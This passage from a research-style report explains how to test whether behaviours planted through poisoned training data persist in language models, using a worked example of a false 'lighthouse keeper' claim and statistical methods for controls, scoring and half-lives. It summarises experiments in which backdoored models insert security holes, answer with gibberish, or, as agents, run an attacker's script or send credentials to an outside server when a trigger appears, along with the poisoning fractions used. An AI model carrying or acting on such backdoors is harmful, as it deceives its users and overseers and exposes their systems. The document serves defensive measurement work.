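| Prompts unlike the planted items | The model has memorised a dialogue and will repeat the claim only in that setting | A request for a catalogue entry, or a question in Spanish |
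| Several random seeds | One run happened to turn out oddly | Three runs of each kind |

The neutral run controls for changes that come with the injected data, which the ordinary control does not. Testers are most likely to skip it because the two seem to do the same job. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small models from scratch and varied one row of text in a single batch early in training. Eight models received a passage about a made-up person, eight a closely matched passage about a real one, eight random characters, and eight kept the original row. Comparing a model that received a passage with one that kept the original row would not isolate the passage's effect, because the passage was only 194 tokens long and the rest of the 1,024-token row also differed. The researchers instead compared models that had received different passages in the same surrounding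 text. Fifty steps later, with all eight seeds, the models predicted the passage they had seen better than models that had seen the other passage did.

The three sets of prompts in the table need no extra training, but they compare a model with itself, so they can't show where a behaviour came from. Even a clean model may react strangely to an unfamiliar word. The prompts do show how far the behaviour extends. If the model also gives the lighthouse keeper as the origin of the "Orvale" wrench, the planted conversations still caused that answer, but they taught the model something broader than the testers intended. Souly and colleagues measured this as near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking trigger on which the model behaved normally, and it stayed high in their fine-tuned models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes both kinds of check, in which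 clean models receive triggered prompts and poisoned models receive prompts with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger.

### Why last week's model is a poor control

Comparing last week's model with this week's requires no extra training, but it can't isolate the effect of the planted conversations. This week's model was also trained on thousands of new ordinary conversations, and the engineers may have made other changes. Suppose last week's model usually replied that it didn't know the Orvane wrench, and an engineer then adjusted the training data so that the assistant would decline fewer questions. This week's model might now make up an origin for any tool it doesn't recognise. The testers would see origin stories appear in the new release, but the planted conversations would have caused only some of them.

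*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem, known as confounding, in research that compares existing models. Newer families of models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Improved designs may explain this, but developers have also been tuning their training data towards the benchmarks over the same years, and comparing releases can't separate the two causes.

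A before-and-after comparison provides some evidence in the lighthouse keeper example, since few other changes would make a model name that occupation. It would provide almost no evidence for the odd preference between two baking methods, because one popular recipe in the week's ordinary data could shift that preference from 48% to 55% between releases.

### Six runs, not 3,000 answers

The six models gave 3,000 answers, and all 180 with the false fact came from the three marker models. If every answer were independent and the planted conversations made no difference, the chance of such a split would be less than one in 10^56. But the testers decided whether to include the conversations only six times, once for each run, and anything else peculiar to a run could affect all 500 of its answers, so the run is the unit of replication. Seeds alone can matter a great deal, as in Pallakonda and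 colleagues' experiment.

A permutation test works with the runs. If the planted conversations had no effect, the six results would have been the same whichever three runs had received them. The number of ways to pick three runs out of six is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20,

and only one of them puts 58, 61 and 61 together. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the testers' claim by chance alone, is therefore 1/20, or 5%. Three runs of each kind can't produce a smaller one, even if the marker models give the false fact every time. Four of each kind can reach 1/70, or 1.4%, and five can reach 1/252. Asking 5,000 questions instead of 500 would measure each model more precisely but leave the p-value at 1/20.

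The two calculations differ most clearly when a run fails. If the marker models had scored 58, 61 and 0, any of the four runs that scored zero could have been the third marker model without changing the result, so the p-value would have been 4/20. The calculation based on answers would still have given an extremely small p-value.

The permutation test assumes that the testers chose at random which runs received the planted conversations. If they train the controls on Monday, install a software update overnight and train the marker models on Tuesday, the update could also explain any difference, and the p-value doesn't account for that. Testers can also use the same three seeds for both kinds of run and compare the models in pairs, which removes some noise. But a paired test only swaps labels within each pair, so three pairs give 2³ = 8 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 1/8.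 Speck and Shepard's eight seeds would allow a p-value as low as 1/256.

A p-value of 5% is modest evidence on its own. But the testers invented the Orvane wrench, so they also know that nobody else has connected it with a lighthouse keeper. Given that, 180 answers against none leaves little doubt that the injected data caused the behaviour. The testers can't rule out other sources for the baking preference in this way, so four or five runs of each kind would be sensible there.

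The estimated effect is

180/1,500 − 0/1,500 = 12 percentage points,

well above the 5% bar. At a true rate of 12%, chance variation between sets of 500 independent answers would be about 7 answers in either direction, so the three marker runs show no sign of the instability that Pallakonda and colleagues found. Three runs are too few to rule it out.

This is the effect of the 120 conversations combined with the rest of the week's data, and it could be different without that data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone but reliably plant one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the clean examples let the model identify the trigger as the feature that goes with the odd behaviour. A team that trained only on the planted conversations, as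 a quick trial, could therefore see no odd behaviour and wrongly conclude that the conversations were harmless.

### Scoring the answers

All of these numbers depend on how the testers decide that an answer contains the false fact. The simplest method is a software search for the word "lighthouse". It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but it misses "the man who tended the harbour light" and wrongly counts a denial such as "I can find no evidence that a lighthouse keeper was involved". The questions must not contain the word, or the model may repeat it from them.

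A language model can instead read each answer and apply a written definition. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way to decide whether their fine-tuned models had complied with a request or refused it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* combines the two methods, counting planted commands by their pattern and then having a model judge whether they would have worked. For the more effective poisoning design, the judge accepted 98.5% of the matches with one type of trigger and 93.7% with the other. This check catches answers that the pattern wrongly counted, but someone still has to read answers that didn't match to find any that the pattern missed.

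The tool company should not use its own altered assistant as the grader, because a model that has learned the false fact may fail to flag it. Testers should also check any model grader's results against human judgments. Six language models did poorly at finding Poison Fountain's errors, although the grader here has the much easier task of recognising one known claim.

For the human check, two people could read all 180 matches, 200 of the other 1,320 answers from the marker models, and 200 answers from the controls. If they find no missed cases among the 200 marker answers, the software has probably missed fewer than 1.5% of the 1,320, by the same arithmetic as for the admission rate. That is up to 20 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 13.3% instead of 12%. The controls show how often the software wrongly counts an ordinary answer as a match. With no matches in 1,500 control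 answers, that probably happens less than 0.2% of the time.

The graders shouldn't know which run an answer came from. Someone who expects the marker models to give the false fact will tend to count a borderline answer, such as "named for a keeper on the coast", when it comes from one of them and ignore it when it comes from a control. Software can shuffle the answers and hide the run numbers until the graders have settled their disagreements. Blinding has limits here, because graders can tell where an answer came from if it plainly mentions a lighthouse keeper. It would work much better in a test of the baking preference, because both kinds of model would name both methods.

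### When the developer can't repeat the run

The tool company can run six rounds of SFT, but a developer that does one large pretraining run a year can't repeat that run. Every substitute that uses less compute changes something about the experiment.

Testers can make all the same comparisons on smaller models, and the results will be sound for those models. König and colleagues point out that only larger runs can show whether the results also hold for the large model. They cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs using a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions often fail when the training recipe changes, and a behaviour that appears only above a certain size can't show up in a small model.

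Another option is to train twice from the same checkpoint, once with the planted items and once without them. Souly and colleagues could do this with Pythia because its developers had published the optimiser states as well as the weights. The optimiser state is the running record that determines the size of each weight adjustment, and a restart without it doesn't reproduce the original training. Restarting also changes when the model sees the items. In *Train Once, Answer All*, hidden watermarks added late in pretraining were easier to detect in the final model than those added early, so a restart near the end could exaggerate the effect of an outsider's pages.

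Fine-tuning the finished model on the planted items takes even less compute but is more misleading. Fine-tuning usually repeats each example several times, whereas pretraining often shows an example once. König and colleagues also note that models typically forget what they saw early in pretraining. In privacy research, substituting fine-tuning for pretraining has led to overestimates of how much training data a model leaks.

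Testers can also remove the items and repeat only one stage of training. This works for the tool company, whose planted conversations enter only at SFT, but not for web pages collected for pretraining, because they have already influenced the weights from which SFT starts. If the same claim entered through both web pages and ratings, removing either set might change nothing, and the testers could wrongly conclude that the data they removed didn't contribute to the behaviour.

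One method needs no second run. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, recommend drawing the marker at random from a list of alternatives before publishing it. The tool company could have listed 200 occupations and drawn one by lot. After training, the testers would measure how probable the model finds each of the 200 as the origin of the wrench's name. If the model never trained on the claim, the draw had no connection with the model, so the chance that the drawn occupation is among the model's top *k* choices is at most

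*k* / 200.

The chance that a first-place ranking is a false positive would therefore be at most 0.5%. The testers can't use this calculation because they chose the lighthouse keeper themselves instead of drawing it at random. Even a random draw would show only that the planted text affected the model, while the control runs show how much more often customers would hear the claim.

Zhang, Das and colleagues explain why some easier comparisons lack this guarantee. Text written after the developer collected its data differs from older text in subject and date, and those differences may make it less familiar to a model. Unpublished drafts are closer in style, but the published version can influence what other people write, and the model may be trained on their writing.

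A developer with a single run can also compare the effects of several markers planted in it. *Train Once, Answer All* reports ten experiments in a single run, which altered 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies and reached similar results. To check for interference, the researchers trained existing models further on the experiments' data and found negligible interactions. König's later paper, co-authored by two of these researchers, Bordt and Pawelczyk, still treats interference as a central threat to single-run designs because every marker changes the same weights.

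### Estimating influence without retraining

Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples responsible for an output. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how the output would change if the developer removed one example and retrained. For a training example *z* and an answer *q*, the score is

∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

L is the model's error on a text, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction of weight change that increases that error fastest. H describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. The score is high when training on *z* pushes the weights in a direction that also makes *q* more likely. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so practical methods approximate it. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens.

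Several studies from 2026 tested how well influence methods work. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. For facts that the models learned only when those sentences were included, they checked which training sentences the influence methods ranked highest. With the best method, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did for models trained on Wikipedia. Many of the rest mentioned only one half.

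Their control runs also show that a model can often answer correctly about a real fact after the sentences supporting it are removed from the training data, which is why testers should prefer invented facts. The model trained on the full Wikipedia text answered about 660 of the tested facts correctly, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of those right, perhaps from related text or lucky guesses.

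Repetition also makes attribution harder, and an outsider's material is usually repetitive. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that two leading methods found fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. They found that the useful signal was in a few tokens and that averaging over a whole document obscured it. Scoring only the most relevant tokens, with a different measure of error, improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

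Another problem is that influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single training example. Removing any one of the 120 conversations would probably change nothing, because the other 119 make the same claim. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence scores may miss such redundancy. Its researchers checked their scores by retraining 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, but they caution that this check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

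Plain text search was a surprisingly strong competitor throughout Yu and colleagues' tests, because distinctive words linked the questions to the right documents. "Orvane" would do the same for the tool company. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that text search did poorly in a test where shared words no longer pointed to the source. *DataDignity* (2026) also warns that a document on the same subject as an answer may not be the one that supplied the fact.

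Results for backdoors are just as uneven. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), gradient-based methods consistently did poorly when poisoned and clean examples were nearly alike, while a method that also used the model's internal representations found almost all the poisoned ones. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that one gradient-based method did much better when it tracked the model's score for the planted answer than when it tracked the error on the whole response. Removing the 10% of examples that this method ranked highest reduced the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

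The tool company's testers know which conversations they planted, so they don't need attribution to find them. Attribution could still identify an unexpected source, such as a real customer who had repeated the lighthouse story. Before blaming that customer for the behaviour, the testers would have to retrain without the customer's conversations, and separately without an equal number of random conversations.

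## How should persistence be measured?

The control runs showed that the 120 planted conversations made the tool company's assistant repeat the lighthouse story in 12% of its answers. But the company retrains the assistant every Sunday, and a story that disappears the following week is a much smaller problem than one that lasts for months. Persistence means that a measurable difference from the control run remains after later training. People use the word for four separate claims, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

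| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour survives later training stages | Results from the marker and control models before and after every stage | A result from the final model alone |
| It survives repeated clean updates | Several further rounds on new data with no injected material | One clean round, or many rounds on the same data |
| It survives in the deployed product | Answers from the complete product, with its real instructions, prompt format and settings | Answers from the bare model in a test script |
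| It returns after apparent removal | A low rate from a large sample, then a higher one in several runs, with no new injected material in between | No cases in a small sample, then a few in the next |

Each training stage needs its own measurement because the same kind of training can deactivate one backdoor and leave another nearly intact. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted through SFT worked more than 90% of the time until a clean round of DPO deactivated it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, DPO hardly changed the attack success rate. Testers who looked only at the final model in the first case would have found nothing, and might have credited the data filters with stopping the attack.

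A clean update is a later round of training that contains no injected material. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) offers a useful design with two kinds of clean update. The researchers planted backdoors in a model, some of them through film reviews. They then trained it on a clean set of the same reviews, and after that on programming and mathematics problems. The first round tests whether correct examples of the same task remove the behaviour, and the second tests whether it survives while the model learns something else. The tool company's weekly conversations mix both kinds of training material.

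The behaviour probably looks less persistent in the company's isolated copy than it would be in a real attack. Each week's new conversations come from customers of the production model, which never learned the lighthouse story, so customers can't put the story back into training by rating it highly.

A claim that a behaviour has returned needs the most care. If testers find 0 cases in 500 answers one week and 5 in 500 the next, the rate may not have changed. With a constant low rate, each of the five cases was equally likely to fall in either week, so all five would fall in the second week 1 time in 32. Testers who compare many pairs of weeks will see this happen by chance.

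*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise of this kind from a low rate. The researchers planted a backdoor in a coding model with 30 billion weights, then gave it clean SFT and RL. In one test the ASR rose from 6 of 100 prompts before RL to 12 of 100 after it, though the paper leaves open whether such increases are reproducible. The strength of this evidence depends on which prompts worked each time, and the totals don't show that. If the original six still worked and six more joined them, a change that lopsided would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. If the original six stopped working and twelve others started, it would happen about 12% of the time. Testers should therefore record the result for each prompt as well as the total.

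### When to measure, and what to hold fixed

The testers first measure last week's model, before they plant anything. They then measure the marker and control models right after the round that contains the planted conversations, at the end of every later training stage, after several clean updates, and finally in a complete copy of the product.

One of these measurements has to serve as the baseline for the rest. A sensible choice is the first one taken once the model can use the test's prompt format, which is not always the earliest measurement. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that point is after SFT. With the more effective trigger, the largest model's ASR averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT and 92.7% at the end. ASR therefore tripled from the pretraining baseline but barely changed after SFT. The pretraining average is also a poor baseline because it covers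 three runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%.

The tool company has only one training stage, so its schedule consists mostly of clean updates. Continuing all six models for ten updates would take 60 training rounds, so the testers continue only one marker model and one control, which takes 20. With only one marker model, they learn how the behaviour fades in one run but not how much runs differ. The test also takes ten weeks, because each update needs a new week of conversations.

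During those ten weeks, the prompts, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words) and the scorer must stay the same. If the testers switch in week six to a scorer that also counts "the man who tended the harbour light", the count may rise without any change in the model. The 500 questions must also stay out of the training data.

However, the product's settings may change in the meantime. An engineer might add an instruction to keep answers under fifty words, which leaves little room for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The testers then need two series of measurements, one with the original settings to track the model and one with the current settings to learn what customers would hear. In the week of the change, they should test the same model with both settings to find out how much of any drop came from the new instruction.

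*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, makes a similar distinction. It recommends always keeping scoring criteria and graders the same across versions and points in time, but standardising prompts and settings only as strictly as the test's purpose requires. The guidance is for tests of ability and excludes red-team tests, but this part is easy to apply to them.

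### From counts to a half-life

Let *t* be the number of clean updates since the round that contained the planted conversations. Four quantities describe what happens to the behaviour.

ASR(*t*) is the share of relevant prompts on which the marker model shows the behaviour after *t* updates. If *C*(*t*) is the same share for the control model, the difference is

*D*(*t*) = ASR(*t*) − *C*(*t*).

The retained fraction compares that with the starting difference:

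*R*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) / *D*(0).

The half-life *h* is the number of updates in which the difference falls by half. If it shrinks by the same proportion at every update, then

*h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(1/*R*(*t*)).

The testers ask the chosen marker model the 500 questions again at the start of the ten weeks. It gives the false fact in 60 answers, close to its earlier 61, and they use 60 as the baseline.

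| Clean updates | Marker model | Control model | Difference | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 12 points | 100% |
| 2 | 30 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 6 points | 50% |
| 4 | 15 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 3 points | 25% |
| 10 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0 points | 0% |

The first four updates give a half-life of 4 × ln 2 / ln 4, or two updates. The company can use this to estimate roughly how much harm the model would have done if it had reached customers. If 100 customers a week had asked about the wrench, about 12 would have heard the story in the first week, 8 or 9 in the second and 6 in the third. About 41 would have heard it over the whole decline, three-quarters of them in the first four weeks.

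The control column contains only zeros, but it would matter for the odd preference between two baking methods. For example, the marker model might prefer the odd method in 70% of answers at first and 68% after four updates, while the control rises from 48% to 55% because a recipe has become popular. The raw ASR would have barely fallen, but the difference between the two models would have dropped from 22 points to 13, a retained fraction of only 59%.

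A half-life is also less precise than it looks. A count of 15 in 500 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.7% to 4.9%. Even if we treat the baseline as exact, the half-life could be between roughly 1.4 and 3.1 updates.

The formula assumes steady decay, but decay is often uneven. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-weight model 3,000 steps of clean SFT, where a step is one adjustment of the weights, and the ASR fell from 100% to 20%. At that rate, the half-life is about 1,290 steps, and the ASR should fall to about 4% after another 3,100. After they continued training on the same data for that long, the ASR was 17%. They then took a model from near the end of that run and trained it for 3,100 steps on data it had not seen, and the ASR dropped to 2%.

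No single half-life fits all three periods. Presumably the model had already learned most of what it could from the old data, so further training on that data changed the weights in ways that hardly affected the backdoor. The new data also consisted of failed attempts at coding tasks, while the old data had successful ones, so its newness may not be the whole explanation. This is a good reason for the tool company to wait for real weekly data instead of running last Sunday's conversations ten times.

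A half-life counted in training stages makes even less sense, because stages vary in length. For the largest model in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, SFT took 7.7 hours and DPO 25 minutes on the same number of processors. Testers should instead report the fraction retained after each stage. They can also report a half-life for clean updates if it stays about the same over several successive intervals. They should never calculate a half-life from a retained fraction of zero, because the formula returns zero updates.

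### One answer or thirty-two

The rates so far are single-sample rates, the chance that one answer to a prompt shows the behaviour. A repeated-sample rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* answers does. If each answer to a prompt has an independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each answer has a 1% chance (*p*) of showing the behavior, the chance that at least one of 32 independent answers shows it is 1 − 0.99^32, or 27.5%. The same model therefore has a rate of 1% per answer or 27.5% per set of 32 answers.

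Whether to use the single-sample or repeated-sample rate depends on the threat. A customer who asks about the Orvane wrench probably asks once, so the single-sample rate describes what customers hear. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses 32 samples because an agent encounters a trigger over many turns and users, and an attacker needs only one success. Its main result is a repeated-sample rate of 92.7% for the largest model, whose single-sample rate is 50.9%.

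Testers can't convert one average into the other with the formula, because it holds only for a single prompt. Imagine 100 prompts with an average rate of 1%. If every prompt has a 1% chance, 32 samples give a repeated-sample rate of 27.5%. If one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the rate is 1% however many samples the testers draw. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. It described each one well, but average success rose much more slowly in most models because some prompts had very low chances of success. The correct average, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it, is

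1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*],

where E means the average over all the prompts.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, the less effective trigger had a single-sample rate of 1.8% in the largest model, which would give a repeated-sample rate of about 44% if all prompts were alike. The researchers measured 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts or in one of the three training runs.

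Repeated sampling also makes ordinary mistakes more likely to appear. If a control model shows the behaviour by accident in 0.1% of answers, sampling 32 answers per prompt will produce it at least once for about 3% of prompts. The control therefore needs the same number of samples per prompt as the marker model.

Zhan and colleagues took one answer per prompt with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Thirty-two greedy answers to the same prompt would be identical, so the repeated-sample rate would equal the single-sample rate. Greedy decoding makes results easy to reproduce, but it can hide a fading behaviour. If the model answers "lighthouse keeper" 5% of the time and "I don't know" 60% of the time, a greedy test will not detect the behaviour, even though one customer in twenty still gets the lighthouse keeper story. Zhan and colleagues' 20% is also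 not comparable with the 92.7% above, even apart from the differences in models and behaviours.

### What a count of zero can establish

After ten clean updates, the marker model gave the false fact in none of its 500 answers. It would be natural to report that the updates had removed it. But ten updates are five half-lives, so if the behaviour had gone on halving every two updates, its rate would now be

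12% × (1/2)^5 = 0.375%.

A model with that rate gives no false answers in 500 with probability

(1 − 0.00375)^500 ≈ 0.15.

About 15% of the time, then, steady fading would produce exactly what the testers saw, so the zero does not prove removal.

A result of zero can set an upper limit on the rate, by the same arithmetic as for the control run and the admission rate. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*, where *n* is the number of answers, gives a limit close to 3/*n* when *p* is small, which medical researchers call the rule of three. With 500 answers, the testers can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%, which is consistent with the predicted 0.375%.

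Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact formula for the bound in small medical trials, 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the accepted chance of error. At 99% confidence, the bound for 500 answers rises to 0.92%. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. Some software instead reports a two-sided interval, whose upper limit *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives as 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 0.74% for 500 answers, so testers should say which they used.

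Testers should not use an ordinary bootstrap when every observed result is zero. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, so if all 500 results are zeros, every new sample will be too. The resulting interval runs from 0% to 0%, which falsely suggests certainty.

They can also turn the calculation round and choose the number of prompts in advance. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with rate *p* at least once, they need

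*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

the formula behind the stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). For a rate of 0.1%, that comes to 2,995 prompts. For the predicted 0.375% it is 798. The testers had the half-life by the fourth update, so they could have worked out then that 500 questions would be too few at the tenth.

The 2,995 prompts should all be different questions. If the story persists for only one phrasing in fifty, a set of 100 phrasings has a 13% chance of including none of those, and asking each one thirty times doesn't change that. If testers do repeat questions, they must use a statistical model that treats answers to the same question as related. In its report on statistical methods for model evaluation, NIST found that such statistical models often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

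Testing for several markers raises the bound further. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) covers bounds for many unobserved outcomes. If ten markers are each tested on 500 answers and none appears, a simple correction puts the bound for all ten together at about 1.1%, compared with 0.6% for a single marker.

All these limits assume that the scorer catches every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero cases, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the tool company's word search finds only 90% of the false answers, its upper bound rises to 0.6%/0.9, or about 0.67%.

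When thousands of prompts are too expensive to run, testers with access to the weights can give the model the start of the sentence about the wrench's name and measure the probability it assigns to "lighthouse keeper". Zhan and colleagues used a related measure, the model's error on the planted response, to study how a backdoor fades. Both measures can still change when the ASR is zero. If the marker model gives the phrase a probability of one in 5,000 and the controls give it one in ten million, some trace remains, even though customers would almost never hear the phrase. This test covers only one wording of the claim, so it can supplement the count but not replace it.

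Testers can also direct the sampling towards rare answers and correct for that with weights, as in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). This method, too, can give an estimate of zero for a behaviour that exists, so the researchers report how often independent runs do this, and testers who use the method should as well.

### The evidence file

Someone who was not involved should be able to recalculate every rate from the stored answers, and to repeat the measurement on a later model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 that includes analysing and reporting results, but it concerns benchmarks and not planted behaviours. For a test of persistence, the file should contain:

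- which of the four claims the testers examined, and the thresholds they set before seeing results;
- the training manifest for the planted items, and a search of every later dataset showing that the clean updates contained none of them;
- a fingerprint of each checkpoint, with its parent, training data, settings and seed;
- the exact prompts, the product's instructions, the prompt format, the sampling settings and the software versions;
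- every complete answer from the marker and control models at every measurement point, with its score;
- the written definition the scorer applied, its version, and the results of the human check;
- the number of prompts and of answers per prompt, and whether each rate is single-sample or repeated-sample;
- the difference from the control and the retained fraction at each point, with the choice of baseline explained;
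- an upper bound beside every zero, with the confidence level;
- every change to the procedure, with measurements from before and after it on the same model;
- failed runs, missed measurements and any checkpoint that the testers left out, with the reason.

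## How long have injected behaviours lasted in experiments?

The tool company's half-life of two updates is made up, and real experiments have produced very different results. In one, 2,000 clean examples removed a planted behaviour almost entirely. In another, a planted behaviour was as common after DPO and RL as before.

### The first results

The question became prominent in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing code with security holes, and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering, and supervised fine-tuning on safe answers weakened them more than other methods did. Zhan and colleagues point out that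 one version of the model inserted slightly more security holes after reinforcement learning than before it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a sign that the model had become better at coding.

Earlier researchers had planted backdoors directly, with a large amount of harmful fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a behaviour would also survive if it came from someone who could only publish text. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used SFT and DPO to train them for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four planted behaviours survived.

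| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion weights, more leaked text than a hand-written extraction prompt got from clean models |
| Favouring one product, or the wrong side of a factual comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the planted side |
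| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

The evidence is stronger for gibberish, which anyone would notice, than for planted preferences. The researchers measured a planted preference by comparing the probabilities of two prewritten statements, such as one in favour of each of two printer brands, and counted a success if the planted one was more probable. A tiny change in the model can change which statement is more probable, so the result shows that the model changed but not how often it would express the planted view to a customer.

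The safety bypass failed, but when its trigger was present, the poisoned models, unlike the clean models, often produced broken, rambling text. Testers who scored only the planted behaviour would have reported that nothing survived.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish behaviour with less poisoned data. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the behaviour still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%.

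### A backdoor that looked weak at first

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extended this work to agents and added RL. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and turned each into an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. Post-training used only clean data, with about 144,000 examples for SFT, 9,400 safety preference pairs for DPO, and 200 command-line tasks for RL.

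The planted behaviour was to respond to either of two triggers by issuing a command that would run a script from an attacker's server. One trigger was an ordinary kind of text that a user's request might contain. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

The researchers trained each poisoned model with three seeds, and one unpoisoned model of each size. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, written on different topics from the poisoned documents, and drew 32 answers to each prompt. The unpoisoned models never showed the behaviour. After post-training, the poisoned ones showed it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger, so there is little doubt that the poison caused it. These are the average rates for the largest model:

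| After this stage | Ordinary trigger, single answer | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 | Rare trigger, single answer | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.8% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 48.7% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 48.3% | 91.3% | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| RL | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

With the rare trigger, the single-answer rate after RL varied greatly between seeds, from 0.2% to 4.0%. With the ordinary trigger, it ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. The ordinary trigger also worked in forms that none of the poisoned documents contained. After SFT, the repeated-sample rate was 92.0% for these new forms and 92.2% for forms that appeared in the documents.

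DPO and RL failed to remove either backdoor, but neither method was a severe test. DPO used a fortieth of the SFT learning rate, and RL included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Heavier training might have removed more of the backdoored behaviour.

The rates were low after pretraining mostly because the test prompts used a chat format, which the model learned only in SFT. But one of the three runs with the ordinary trigger already had a high repeated-sample rate before SFT, so the format doesn't explain every run. After SFT, all three runs had rates above 83%.

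A developer who tested the weakest of the three after pretraining, when its rate was 1.3%, could easily have approved it. A few hours of clean training would then have made the backdoor work on most prompts. Testers who want an early answer should therefore give a copy of the pretrained model a round of SFT before they test it. In this experiment, SFT on the largest model took less than 4% as much processor time as pretraining. Measuring the probability of the planted text would also work before SFT, because it doesn't require a chat format.

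The form of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. The rates in the table come from documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. When the documents were instead imitation conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the largest model's repeated-sample rate after RL was only 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one.

The researchers suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of response but don't correct what the model has learned as fact. The models may also have learned less from the imitation conversations in the first place. Because the test worked poorly on pretrained models, the results can't separate these two explanations.

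Fewer poisoned documents left much weaker backdoors. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents instead of roughly 500,000, the largest model showed the behaviour in 0.07% of answers to prompts with the rare trigger. In five runs with 250 documents across the three model sizes, the behaviour never appeared after any stage of post-training. The same number had made models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish, but that result doesn't carry over to a more complex behaviour that has to survive post-training.

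More documents didn't always produce a stronger backdoor. With the rare trigger, a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on a 40-billion-token dataset containing 50,000 of the documents, had a repeated-sample rate of 20.8% after RL. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many of the documents averaged 4.0%. The higher figure comes from one run, so its random seed may explain the difference.

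### Models that arrive with a backdoor

An outsider who publishes a model can make sure the behaviour works before the developer begins training. Zhan and colleagues studied this case using three open coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They trained each one to issue a command that sends a file of login credentials to an outside server when a trigger appeared in its task or in the code it was reading. Before any clean training, all three did this on 100% of the test inputs.

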